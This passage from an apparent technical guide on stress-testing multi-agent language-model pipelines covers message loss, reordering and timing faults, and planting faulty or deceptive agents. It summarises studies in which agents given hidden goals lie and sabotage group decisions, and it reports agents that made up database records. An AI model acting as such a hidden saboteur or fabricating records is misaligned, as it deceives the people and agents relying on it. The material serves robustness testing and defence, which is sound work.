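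Adding a second path mainly removed visible failures. In matched runs with complete records, the failure rate fell from 94.6% in the sequential pipeline to 32.1% in the flat one, but the share of all runs that failed silently barely changed, from 17.6% to 16.6%. Silent failures made up under a fifth of the sequential pipeline's failures and just over half of the flat one's. A team that judged the change by its error log would overestimate the improvement.

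### Resending messages and checking evidence

Zhou and colleagues tested two protections. The first resends a message that gets no response and suppresses duplicates, so that a resent request does not repeat an action. The second checks whether the evidence is consistent and contains what the task requires, and fetches the information again from its source if the check fails.

Of 106 runs that failed without protection, resending repaired 72 and the evidence check repaired the other 34, with no overlap. Resending raised success from 0% to 100% for lost and duplicated messages. It did little for partial evidence, because the message had arrived and nothing triggered a resend. The evidence check raised success with partial evidence from 55.6% to 100%, but it can't inspect a message that never arrives.

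In a separate test on forum tasks, the evidence check raised the success rate from 44.4% to 77.8% with partial evidence and from 33.3% to 77.8% with corrupted evidence. The pipeline had the same success rate without faults.

Fetching again works only if the new copy avoids the fault. Zhou and colleagues tested this by letting the same corruption spread to more paths. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded with both protections on.

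| Where the corruption strikes | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 18 | 18 |
| First handoff and every fresh copy sent afterwards | 0 | 18 |
| Every path for evidence | 0 | 0 |

Without protection, the sequential pipeline failed every run in all three conditions, while the flat one did equally well with or without it. Each figure rests on few runs, and 18 successes out of 18 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 15%, but the pattern does not depend on such precision. A second copy of corrupted evidence contains the same error, and a common cause, such as a web page that all three researchers read, can corrupt every path at once.

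The check also needs a list of what counts as adequate evidence. For the Øresund question, the software can reject a report with no opening year, but it would have to compare the year with a trusted source to detect that 1999 is false, because the format alone doesn't show this. Fetching again only when a check fails, rather than in every run, saved two requests per clean run, or 15.4% of requests in the sequential pipeline and 13.3% in the flat one.

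After detecting a damaged message, a system still has to recover from it. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) replaced, deleted and shuffled parts of agents' outputs before they reached other agents. On tasks that involved building graphical interfaces, these changes cut MetaGPT's success rate from 70.5% to 22.6%. The MA-Mesh system, in which agents check each other's work and a supervisor replaces an agent that keeps failing the checks, fell only from 75.3% to 67.9%. All systems used gpt-4.1-mini, which is far behind current models.

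A rival system with agents that challenge and inspect messages identified 86% of the affected agents, slightly more than MA-Mesh's 82%, but succeeded on only 47.4% of tasks. EvoMAC identified none of the affected agents but succeeded on 63.7% of tasks, perhaps because its agents revise their work repeatedly. A tester should therefore measure detection and recovery separately.

### Wrong evidence behind a right answer

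A run can also succeed after an agent has accepted wrong evidence. In one part of the protection study, without protection, Zhou and colleagues' flat pipeline completed every run with an injected fault, but an agent accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of those runs. The evidence check removed all of these recorded acceptances without changing the success rate, so a tester who looked only at outcomes would have missed the check's effect.

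Such errors matter if a later task uses the same information. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with groups of agents that shared medical or disaster reports, some of them false. Averaged over seven GPT, Gemini and Qwen models and three settings, the groups answered 64.7% of questions correctly but identified the unreliable agent only 14.3% of the time. They often answered correctly because the question did not depend on the false facts. When Wan and colleagues asked for broader clinical plans based on shared records that still contained errors, 43% of the plans were inconsistent with those based on the correct records.

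In the Øresund pipeline, the verifier might accept a false report about the bridge's length while correctly passing the opening year. The user gets the right answer, but if the pipeline saves its findings, a later user who asks about the length may get a wrong one. A test of a pipeline with shared memory should therefore include a later question that depends on the damaged message.

### Information lost before sending

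An interceptor between two agents treats the sender's message as correct. But agents often summarise their work for the next agent, and the summary can leave out something important. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* warns that critical details often disappear after several handoffs through a coordinating agent.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (August 2026) examines how restrictions on an agent's work weaken when they are handed to another agent. Shortening a handoff can turn an order to stop into a caveat. Placing a deadline before the restriction can make the next agent treat the order to stop as a change to ongoing work. An agent may also pass on an unresolved approval in a way that turns a named person's duty into an optional check for the next agent.

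Some information is lost because the sender cannot yet tell that it matters. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested chains of agents that had to work out rules from observations spread over several agents' turns. Early agents left out observations whose importance they could not see, and later agents could not recover them. Every model lost information this way, and most of the loss arose because agents wrote each note from the previous one. When agents instead wrote each note from the full record, with the same 300-character limit, the two strongest models regained 70% and 82% of the loss in the cases where it was largest.

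The tester has to compare each handoff with the sender's full record to catch such losses, since a message may already be incomplete when it is sent. This comparison also helps the tester choose faults to inject. For example, the tester can remove a restriction that real summaries tend to drop, then check whether the next agent asks about it or carries on without it.

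## Changing the order and timing of messages

A tester can disturb a pipeline just by changing when messages arrive, without losing or altering any of them. In the Øresund pipeline, researchers A, B and C work at the same time, so their reports can reach the verifier in any order. If the pipeline's answer changes when C's report arrives before A's, the answer depends partly on which website happened to load fastest.

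### Which messages can change places

Some orders could never occur in a real run. C cannot report on a question before the planner has sent it, for example. In 1978, Leslie Lamport gave a rule for telling possible orders from impossible ones. Event x happens before event y if at least one of these conditions holds:

- x and y occur in the same process (here, the same agent), and x comes first.
- x is the sending of a message, and y is its receipt.
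- x happens before some event z, and z happens before y.

Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other. The definition doesn't use clock time. Agent A may send its report ten minutes before agent B does, but the two events are still concurrent if no chain of messages leads from one to the other.

The three reports in the example are concurrent, so the verifier can receive them in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. New dependencies can appear during a run. For example, if the verifier reads A's report and then asks B to check it, B's reply must come after A's report. If A sends a report and then a correction, the tester should swap them only if the real channel could deliver the correction first.

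### Identical copies of a program

Engineers rely on message order to keep copies of a service identical. In state machine replication, several machines run the same deterministic program, meaning one whose next state depends only on its current state and next input. If the copies start in the same state and receive the same inputs in the same order, they stay identical, and any copy can replace one that crashes. Agreeing on the order is a consensus problem, which no deterministic protocol is guaranteed to solve if messages can take arbitrarily long and a machine may crash.

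This method fails when the language model picks its words partly at random. Two verifiers with the same prompt could read the same three reports in the same order, and one might accept the year 2000 while the other rejects it. Their contexts would then differ, so they may continue to give different answers even if their later inputs are identical.

The usual fix is to call the model once, record its reply and give that reply to every copy as an input. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes software that enforces determinism this way, by replaying recorded steps after a crash. This keeps the copies consistent, but they all share one recorded verdict, so their agreement doesn't make that verdict more reliable.

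Message order affects only some steps. Suppose A and C report 2000 and B reports 1999. If ordinary code waits for all three reports and counts the votes, every order gives two votes for 2000. If a deadline stops the code after two reports, it confirms 2000 only in the two orders where B comes last. In the other four, each year has one vote. The result can depend on order even when the step doesn't use a language model.

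### The reordering test

To test for an order effect, the tester records the reports of A, B and C from one run and delivers them to the verifier in all six orders, with their content unchanged. The verifier and writer then run live, at least twice for each order. The tester compares the final answers in pairs:

order effect = disagreement between runs with different orders − disagreement between runs with the same order

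If reruns of the same order disagree 8% of the time and runs with different orders disagree 19% of the time, the order effect is 11 percentage points. This estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance. The tester should resample whole questions to compute its confidence interval. The tester should also compare accuracy across orders, because a pipeline may give different wrong answers without becoming less accurate.

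A test should deliver messages the same way the real system does. Some agents receive all the reports in one prompt, while others read each report as it arrives and take notes or act before the next one. A test that puts all the reports in one prompt would miss any effect of those early notes or actions.

Eight concurrent messages have 40,320 possible orders, so tests of larger pipelines have to sample them. In *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used eight of the 720 possible orders of six documents and ran each order twice. Two runs per order are enough to measure how much results vary between reruns, and any further runs are better used to test more orders. Rotations such as ABC, BCA and CAB are also useful because they put every report in every position once.

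A tester can estimate the average effect of reordering messages from a small sample of orders, but may miss a rare, harmful one. If one order in 100 leads to a wrong answer, the tester needs to try about 300 random orders for a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

When some messages depend on others, the tester can shuffle them all and discard the impossible orders. It is faster to build an order one message at a time, choosing at random among those that could come next, but this produces some orders more often than others. Suppose A's correction must follow A's report, and B's report can arrive at any time. Only one of the three possible orders starts with B's report, but the faster method produces it half the time.

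### Order effects when the evidence stays the same

In *MOC*, a method for passing messages between agents, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) contrast language agents with graph neural networks. Many graph neural networks add up numerical messages, so their order doesn't affect the result. Agents' messages are instead joined into one text. Most language models process each word using only the words before it, so if agent A's report comes before agent B's, A's can influence how the model processes B's. If an agent takes notes after each message, its early impressions can also affect how it handles every later message.

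In *ChronosAttack*, a security study, Moafi and Vashagh (2026) measured how the order of reports affected an invented decision. An agent chose among three tree-planting programmes after reading four reports, on fairness, heat reduction, tree survival and cost. It read one report at a time and made a provisional choice after each. They told it in the prompt that arrival order did not indicate importance. They ran all 24 orders ten times with each of four models.

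| Model | Disagreement, same order | Disagreement, different orders | Order effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10% | 13% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 30% | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% | 52% | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 47% | 20 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed across orders almost as often as Qwen3, but much of its disagreement also appeared in the baseline reruns, which kept the order the same. To test whether the effects could be due to chance, Moafi and Vashagh randomly reassigned the order labels 999 times for each model. No reassignment produced as strong a link between order and choice as the real data.

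This task probably produces larger order effects than a factual question would, because no programme was the right answer, each was best on at least one report, and the models ran with little or no reasoning. When two of three reports agree on the year a bridge opened, order has less room to affect the answer.

A different experiment is to change the order in which the agents work. In *Everyone Contributes!*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025) arranged three small models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and SmolLM2-1.7B) in a chain and tried all six orders. Each model read either the previous model's output or all earlier outputs, and the last model's answer counted as the team's. When SmolLM2, the smallest model, went last, accuracy was 44% to 56% on general knowledge and 61% to 72% on school mathematics. When either of the others went last, accuracy was 69% to 78% on general knowledge and 90% to 96%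 on mathematics.

When Qwen3 or Llama came last, swapping the first two models changed accuracy by at most three points, so most of the effect came from which model gave the final answer. Liang and colleagues did not report reruns of the same order, so the small differences could be ordinary variation between runs. Unlike the reordering test, rearranging a chain changes which agents depend on which.

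### Acting before all the evidence arrives

Arrival order matters more when an agent can act before all its input has arrived. Ren and colleagues gave search agents six documents that lacked one fact needed for the answer, and allowed one search to find it. In one case, the agent had to compare the dates on which two film directors died. If an early document named a director, the agent could look up his biography, but if the name came late, the agent used its search to find out who he was.

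The agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash or GPT-5.6 Luna. When they decided what to search for after receiving only two of the six documents, changing the order of the documents changed what they retrieved, with an order effect of 11.6 to 23.8 points. The effect mostly disappeared when they waited for all six. Sorting the first two documents into a fixed order didn't help, because the agents still lacked the other four.

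The effect also persisted after the delay ended. Once all six documents had arrived, Ren and colleagues asked agents that had searched early what they would look for next. The agents' proposed searches still showed an order effect of 5.5 to 14.7 points. A tester who checks only that every message eventually arrived would miss this effect.

Waiting often improved accuracy too. On one set of comparison questions, it raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 30.3 points, but on two other sets it made little difference. When GPT-5.6 Luna could search a second time, it was slightly more accurate when it decided early than when it waited (43.6% against 40.9%), although the documents it found then depended more on arrival order.

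In *Async-RBench* (October 2026), Zeng, Ou and colleagues tested longer tasks in which a main agent delegates work to several subagents. The main agent either received all the results together after every subagent had finished (batched delivery) or kept working and received results one at a time (asynchronous delivery). Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, attempted 200 tasks three times in each mode. Mean success fell from 29.7% with batched delivery to 26.0% with asynchronous.

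Success fell for all nine models, by 1.0 to 6.0 points. If the delivery mode had no effect, all nine rates would move in the same direction only about once in 256 experiments. But the subagents redid their work in each mode and could produce different results, so the test did not isolate the effect of reordering.

Zeng and colleagues describe two ways in which asynchronous runs failed on tasks that had succeeded with batched delivery, without claiming that the delivery mode was the cause:

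- Ending too early: in a scheduling task, the main agent gave its final answer while a subagent still held one of the required sets of plans. The shutdown cancelled that subagent.
- Acting on assumptions: in a database recovery task, two main agents opened the database before any report had arrived. They then made up records instead of decoding the encrypted log.

The benchmark also scores how the main agent responds to each late result, giving equal weight to its actions and the outcome. The mean score was 40.2 out of 100 when an outdated report arrived after a newer one and 8.6 when a report arrived twice. A good response to a duplicate is to leave finished work alone, but agents may redo it. Other low scores came from runs that ended before the report arrived, which scored zero.

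Telling three of the models to rebuild their plan after every result raised their overall scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points. A new plan helps little if the agent can't tell which earlier work is still valid. For example, one subagent may report that all tests pass, and another may then change the code. The report was true when it was sent, and no later message marks it as out of date.

### Outdated data and misordered actions

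In a June 2026 study, Khan precisely defines such problems and calls them concurrency anomalies. One is stale generation, which occurs when another agent changes a value after the first agent has read it but before the first agent writes its result. For example, suppose an agent reads a travel date of 14 June and spends several seconds writing a booking request. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June, and the first agent books the old date. Model calls take seconds or minutes, which leaves plenty of time for this to happen.

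Khan ran six team designs based on public examples 100 times each with GPT-4o. Stale generation occurred in 90 of the 100 runs of the design with a shared, editable workspace, and in none of the 500 runs of the other designs. It was also absent from 600 traces in the MAST collection. This test matters less for pipelines whose agents only pass messages than for those whose agents edit the same records.

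Reading outdated data does not always change an agent's decision. In other sessions, Khan found cases where an agent had read a record before anyone had filled it in, then asked the agent again with the value supplied. Agents reviewing a document changed their decision in all 43 cases, while agents writing a definition changed theirs in none of 100, because their work did not depend on what they had read.

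Tool calls can also take effect in the wrong order. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, runs all the tool calls in one model reply at the same time by default. Khan tested LangGraph with five steps for launching a database, from creating it to sending it live traffic. The models listed the calls in the right order, but the fastest call took effect first. In some runs, traffic went to a database that did not exist yet.

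In 24 of the 33 replies with several tool calls, the calls took effect out of order. They always took effect in order when the delays were equal, or when Khan made the framework finish each call before starting the next. The problem depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o mini put several calls in one reply in all 30 of its runs, Llama 3.2 did so in three of 30, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. The tools and their delays were simulated, so 24 in 33 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

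LangGraph collects the results in the order of the requests, so all 33 conversation logs looked correct despite the fault. To catch misordered actions, a tester needs each tool to record when its action took effect, and should vary the tools' delays.

### Teams that divide their own work

How a team assigns work determines which timing faults it is prone to. Mieczkowski and colleagues compared preassigned and self-organising teams of up to five agents that worked on 20 programming subtasks. In preassigned teams, every agent had fixed subtasks. In self-organising teams, the agents exchanged messages and chose their own.

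| Median result | Preassigned | Self-organising |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Slowest agent's time beyond the round's average | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

In self-organising teams, agents edited the same file at the same time and overwrote each other's work without warning. They also replaced files that teammates had finished earlier, and started subtasks that depended on code that did not exist yet. According to Mieczkowski and colleagues, these conflicts caused the extra test failures.

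Self-organising teams also sent more messages and had more rounds in which agents talked but finished nothing. If every agent can write to every other, a team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 channels. Five agents therefore have ten channels, compared with four if one agent coordinates the other four.

Slow agents hurt preassigned teams more than self-organising ones, because in preassigned teams faster agents couldn't take over their work. The gap was widest when subtasks depended on one another.

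The delays in this experiment arose naturally. A tester can also inject delays by holding back one agent's model replies for a fixed time, then measuring how much later the team finishes. For a self-organising team, the more revealing test is to delay the message in which one agent claims a subtask, so that another agent claims it too.

### The cost of enforcing an order

Enforcing an order makes agents wait. Amdahl's law, which Mieczkowski and colleagues used to predict team speed, gives an upper limit on the gain from adding agents. If a share p of the work can run in parallel, n agents can finish at most

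1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

times as fast as one. Five agents can be up to 3.6 times as fast if 90% of the work is parallel, but only 1.7 times as fast if half of it is. Each unnecessary ordering rule lowers p.

Waiting for all the evidence can add little time when the final answer needs it anyway. Ren and colleagues tested a compromise in which an agent starts on each part of a question as soon as that part's documents arrive. A rule set in advance determines which part may use a shared search, regardless of the order in which the parts finish. The compromise brought the order effect on retrieved documents to within one point of zero. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent took 26.5 seconds on average, compared with 27.3 seconds when the same program waited for all the documents.

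More time is lost when one slow agent delays an answer that the others could settle without it. If A and B agree after 25 seconds and C takes a minute, a verifier that waits for C more than doubles the time. Under the two-vote rule, C's report cannot change the result once A and B agree, so the verifier can safely stop early and should wait for C only if they disagree.

Khan compared two ways to protect shared data. The first, locking, lets only one agent at a time use a record. In a three-agent support task with Claude Sonnet 4.5, locking roughly doubled the cost and raised the median time from 10.5 to 21.4 seconds. The second lets agents work freely, checks before saving whether the data they read has changed, and redoes the work if it has. In a test with GPT-4o mini, this added tokens in proportion to the share of work redone, about 11% more when one attempt in ten had to be repeated.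 Checking before saving suits data that agents rarely change at the same time, but it cannot undo an email or a payment that an agent has already sent.

Moafi and Vashagh tested four ways to stop arrival order from influencing a decision. Waiting for all the reports and presenting them in a fixed order makes the prompt the same whatever order they arrive in, but the fixed order can still bias the decision toward one option. Using a random order only replaces one accidental order with another. Taking a majority vote across all 24 orders needed 24 model calls per decision instead of five, and it gave no decision in 30% of Qwen3's cases.

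The fourth method summarises each report separately and puts the summaries in a fixed order for the final decision. It worked best in the tree-planting task and took only five or six calls. However, it moved 30% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's choices from one programme to another, even when the reports arrived in their usual order. A designer who adds such a step therefore needs new clean runs, because the old baseline no longer describes the pipeline.

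## Adding faulty or hostile agents

A tester can also introduce a faulty or hostile agent, for example by replacing researcher C in the Øresund pipeline with one that makes mistakes or lies. Such an agent can answer follow-up questions and defend a false year against objections, which an altered message cannot do.

### Four kinds of bad agent

| Bad agent | How to build it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
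| Weaker model | Run C on a smaller or older model | Whether other agents correct honest mistakes |
| Scripted errors | Insert chosen wrong answers into C's messages | How much error the pipeline can absorb |
| Told to disrupt | Give C a hidden goal in its prompt | Whether other agents resist persuasion |
| Adaptive | Let C learn from the others' reactions, or tell each of them something different | How much harm a skilled attacker can do |

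A weak agent may improve during a run. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) grouped two weak agents (GPT-3.5 Turbo) with four stronger ones (GPT-4o mini) and one that lied. In one set-up, the weak agents' accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 23% to 49% during the discussion, while the stronger agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 50%. A hostile agent has no reason to accept corrections, so a pipeline that can handle a weak researcher may still fail against a lying one.

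Scripted errors give the tester exact control over the number and type of mistakes, whereas an agent told to disrupt has to produce them itself. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods. With GPT-3.5, inserting errors into messages lowered performance by 12.1%, and rewriting an agent's prompt so that it made subtle errors lowered it by 11.4%. With GPT-4o, inserted errors lowered performance by 11.3% and the rewritten prompt lowered it by 18.2%. GPT-4o followed the hidden instruction well, while GPT-3.5 agents sometimes lost track of it or failed to make an error, so the result of the prompt method depends partly on how good the model is at sabotage.

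A hostile agent's hidden goal also matters. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) includes some hostile agents that promote an assigned wrong answer and others that only have to lead the group away from the truth. An agent without an assigned answer must first work out which answer is right, so a weak model may argue for the truth by mistake.

Adaptive agents are harder to build. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) compares a prompted attacker with one trained on a model of how the honest agents behave. An agent can tell different agents different things only if it has separate channels to at least two of them. In the Øresund pipeline, Researcher C writes only to the verifier, so the planner is the better place to test this behavior.

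A defence against one kind of attacker may not stop another. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked 15 honest Llama 3.2 3B agents to agree on a number while hostile agents pushed some of them towards higher numbers and others towards lower ones. Discarding the highest and lowest proposals restored agreement in nearly every run. But these attackers always proposed extreme numbers, and Anand and Pappas note that an attacker that stays within the honest agents' range could evade the filter.

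### Agreeing on a number

Honest agents may fail to agree even when nobody is trying to stop them. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (March 2026), Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer gave each honest agent a random whole number from 0 to 50. The agents had no reason to prefer any number over another. In every round, all the agents proposed a number, gave a public reason and voted on whether to stop. The run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement was valid only if all the honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

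| Runs without hostile agents | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt mentions possible traitors | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt does not warn of traitors | 75.4% |

Berdoz and colleagues say the last prompt doesn't mention traitors, but the version they print says there are none and tells the agents to trust each other. The 16-point gap is therefore between a prompt with a warning and one with a reassurance, and the warning alone may have a smaller effect.

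They then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones, all running Qwen3-14B. Even one hostile agent sharply reduced valid agreement. Most failed runs reached the time limit, and few ended with an invalid result, so the attackers damaged liveness much more than safety.

The design made this outcome more likely. Hostile agents were prompted to prevent agreement and to treat a timeout as a win, and they were given no false number to promote. Stopping also required votes from two-thirds of all agents, including the hostile ones. With three or four hostile agents, that meant eight votes, so all eight honest agents had to vote to stop unless an attacker joined them. Attackers could therefore delay the end by withholding their votes, without persuading anyone.

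The study tested only one hostile strategy, on two small models from the same family, and hostile agents could not send different messages to different agents. Each setting had only 25 runs. If 15 of 25 runs succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 41% to 77%. The paper also reports 600 runs without hostile agents, although 12 settings with 25 runs each would give 300.

### Results with newer models

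Newer models can agree far more often than older ones. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) had 36 agents choose between red and blue. The agents earned a reward only if they all chose the same colour, with half earning more for red and half for blue. GPT-5.6 Sol agents agreed in 129 of 180 games. Agents using six older open models agreed in only 2 of 1,080 games under the same conditions.

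The network still mattered. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents in tight clusters of four failed in all 30 games when they could not send messages, but succeeded in 18 of 30 when they could write to their neighbours.

Agreement also depends on the task. *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) describes an experiment in which each agent had one private fact about how many workers a business needed. When agents explained their estimates, 220 of 240 groups reached an accurate answer and near-agreement. In a harder version with a duplicated contract and a cancelled one, only 92 of 240 did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in all 40 of its runs on the harder task, and GPT-5.6 Terra in two of 40.

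Neither experiment included hostile agents. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested groups of agents that included a liar. The agents ran GPT-5.5, Grok-4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro with little or no reasoning. These models are recent but not today's best. Each of five agents saw part of a story in which characters moved an object between containers, and the group had to work out where the object ended up.

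With five honest agents, a majority of the group found the correct location in 72.5% of runs. When one of the two witnesses to the last move lied, this fell to 14.2%. Both figures exclude that witness's vote. Grok-4.5 did best without the liar and worst with it. About half of the failed runs with a liar ended with a majority for the false location, and the rest ended with no majority. Unlike the attackers in Berdoz and colleagues' experiment, these liars had a particular false answer to promote, and they often succeeded.

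### How many bad agents, and where

The position of a bad agent can matter as much as the number. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested a mixture of agents, in which models pass answers through layers to a final model, the aggregator. The test used two layers of three agents. The aggregator had to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage it could not see, so it relied on the second layer's arguments. The honest agents in both layers had the right answer in their prompts.

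In the most severe case, each agent saw only part of the passage. The group answered 92.8% of questions correctly, but one deceptive agent in the second layer cut this to 44.3%. The aggregator alone scored 37.9%. Removing the deceptive agent's message raised accuracy by 45 points, even though the group then lacked that agent's part of the passage, so the deception did much more harm than the missing text.

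The effect was smaller on open-ended questions, where a group with a Llama 3.1 70B aggregator won 49.2% of comparisons with a reference model. When one Llama 3.1 405B agent became deceptive, the win rate fell to 37.9%, about the same as the aggregator's on its own.

The next table gives accuracy on the passage questions when every agent except the aggregator saw the whole passage. A promoter argues for a wrong answer that its prompt presents as right. An opposer also argues against the right answer.

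| Deceptive agents | Promoters | Opposers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| One, in the second layer | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| Three, filling the second layer | 87.2% | 64.2% |
| Three, filling the first layer | 66.7% | 23.2% |
| Six, filling both layers | 27.2% | 8.2% |

Three opposers did more harm in the first layer than in the second, even though the honest agents after them had the passage and the right answer. Wolf and colleagues explain that liars in the second layer had read honest arguments, which weakened their deception. When the researchers told those liars to ignore the first layer, liars closer to the aggregator did more harm. The most dangerous position therefore depends on how the bad agent works.

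Huang and colleagues put one faulty agent into six systems running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Performance on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation fell by an average of 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of creating errors, so the size of the hierarchical systems' advantage is uncertain.

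Zhou and colleagues later found almost no difference between hierarchical and sequential pipelines when messages were lost or damaged, but their hierarchical design was different from Huang and colleagues'. Huang and colleagues had several agents work on the same subtask and another agent compare their answers, whereas Zhou and colleagues had one worker supply all the evidence. Having a second answer to compare probably helps more than having a supervisor.

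A faulty agent that assigns work may also do more damage than one that carries it out. In MetaGPT, the programming score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. The difference is only about eight problems out of 164, but Huang and colleagues found a similar gap in Camel.

Inserted errors sometimes improved results, by up to 12.1% in a debate system. In one Camel run, an agent noticed an inserted bug and asked for a correction. The rewrite also fixed an older bug that no agent had mentioned. In a three-agent coding system, telling agents to challenge each other and adding an inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost to a faulty agent.

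A tester can start by placing one bad agent in each position in turn, then add more until there are more bad agents than the group is meant to tolerate. Replacing honest agents keeps the group the same size. If the tester instead adds a ninth agent to a group of eight, the matched clean run also needs nine agents, because larger groups can have more trouble agreeing.

A run with a silent agent helps separate the effect of a lie from the effect of losing a working agent. Yan and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.5. Most of the remaining agents found the right location in 93 of 120 runs when a key witness left without giving evidence, but in only 37 when the witness lied and then left.

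### When honest agents adopt a false answer

In the classical model of Byzantine faults, a correct node follows its program whatever messages it receives. False messages from other nodes cannot make it faulty, so a system that starts with f faulty nodes still has f at the end. But a language agent's next output depends on all the text in its context, including any false messages, so an honest agent can follow its instructions and still accept a false answer, defend it and pass it on.

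Suppose a group has n agents, of which f are hostile, and a share c of the honest agents holds the false answer after a discussion. The number of agents with that answer is then

f + c(n − f)

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured c in groups of ten agents that discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. They tested six smaller models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-120B, and privately asked each honest agent for its answer after every round.

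| Hostile agents | Honest agents with the false answer at the end | Total with the false answer, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 44.8% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 60.5% | 7.2 |

A protocol that meets the classical one-third bound can tolerate three faulty agents out of ten. These groups started within that limit, but even one liar left five agents with the false answer on average. Extra honest agents gave little protection. On the same questions, 45.6% of honest agents adopted the false answer when paired with one liar, compared with 39.3% in groups of ten, a difference that could be due to chance.

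Starting with the right answer did not reliably protect a model either. Two models each gave correct answers for 85% of the facts before the discussion, but one then abandoned 25% of its correct answers and the other abandoned 80%.

An agent can reason well and still accept a lie it has no way to check. In Yan and colleagues' stories, honest agents could not check a liar's account of a move because they had not seen it. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) gives a clearer case of discussion making agents less reliable. GPT-4.1 recognised every planted falsehood when it had the full news article. But when each agent had only part of the article and one promoted a falsehood, 37.4% of the normal agents repeated it in their own conclusions.

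Stronger models can also be misled when the protocol gives a lying agent more influence. In another test by Lee and colleagues, agents gave more weight to answers reported with high confidence, and one liar always reported complete confidence. The accuracy of honest GPT-5 agents fell from 85% to 17%, although the test used only 30 questions.

Removing a hostile agent may not stop its lie from spreading. In the GPT-5.5 runs where the witness lied and left before the discussion, honest agents kept repeating the lie to each other. By the last round, 197 of 480 still endorsed it. A pipeline that restarts a compromised agent therefore also has to remove or correct the claims other agents have copied from it.

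In the Øresund pipeline, researchers A, B and C don't read each other's reports. If the builder lets them discuss their findings before reporting, a hostile C needs to persuade only A for the false year to get two votes.

### Counting changes from right to wrong

To measure how a fault spreads, the tester asks every honest agent for its answer before the discussion and again after each round. The tester should ask each question in a separate model call with a copy of the agent's context, so that neither the question nor the answer affects the discussion.

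Public messages alone can understate how often honest agents adopt a false answer. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with three liars, the honest agents gave the false answer when asked privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in 19.7%. The private question asked for an answer based on both the agent's knowledge and the discussion, so some agents might have reported what the group seemed to think. However, the false answers persisted when the researchers asked for the agents' own views.

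Agents change some of their answers without any influence from other agents. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave GPT-4o agents multiple-choice questions on which they had disagreed. When the agents reconsidered without seeing any other answers, they changed 37% of their own. Of the answers they kept, 29.3% switched to another agent's answer when the agents saw the others' choices. Of those 960 switches, 295 went from right to wrong, 349 from wrong to right, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

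A count of changed answers would therefore mix persuasion with ordinary variation, and corrections with new mistakes. A better measure starts with the honest agents that were right before the discussion:

harmful change = honest answers that go from right to wrong / honest answers that were right at first

The tester calculates the harm in runs with the hostile agent and in matched runs where an honest agent takes its place. The difference is the extra harm the hostile agent causes.

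Suppose A and B each answer 100 questions before a discussion with C, and 160 of their 200 answers are right. After a discussion with a hostile C, 56 of the 160 (35%) become wrong. With an honest C, 16 (10%) become wrong. Making C hostile therefore raises the share of right answers that become wrong by 25 percentage points. Having A and B reconsider alone would show how much of the 10% comes from ordinary variation.

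The tester should also record changes from wrong answers to right ones, because a defence that stops all persuasion would stop these too. Hao and colleagues identified the agents most likely to switch answers and told them to think independently. The agents made fewer harmful changes but also fewer corrections, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

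## Applying Byzantine quorum results to agent votes

Honest agents in a pipeline can outvote a hostile one only if there are enough of them. Distributed-systems theory gives exact minimum group sizes, but those minimums depend on assumptions that language agents often violate.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), imagined a commanding general who sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

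- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

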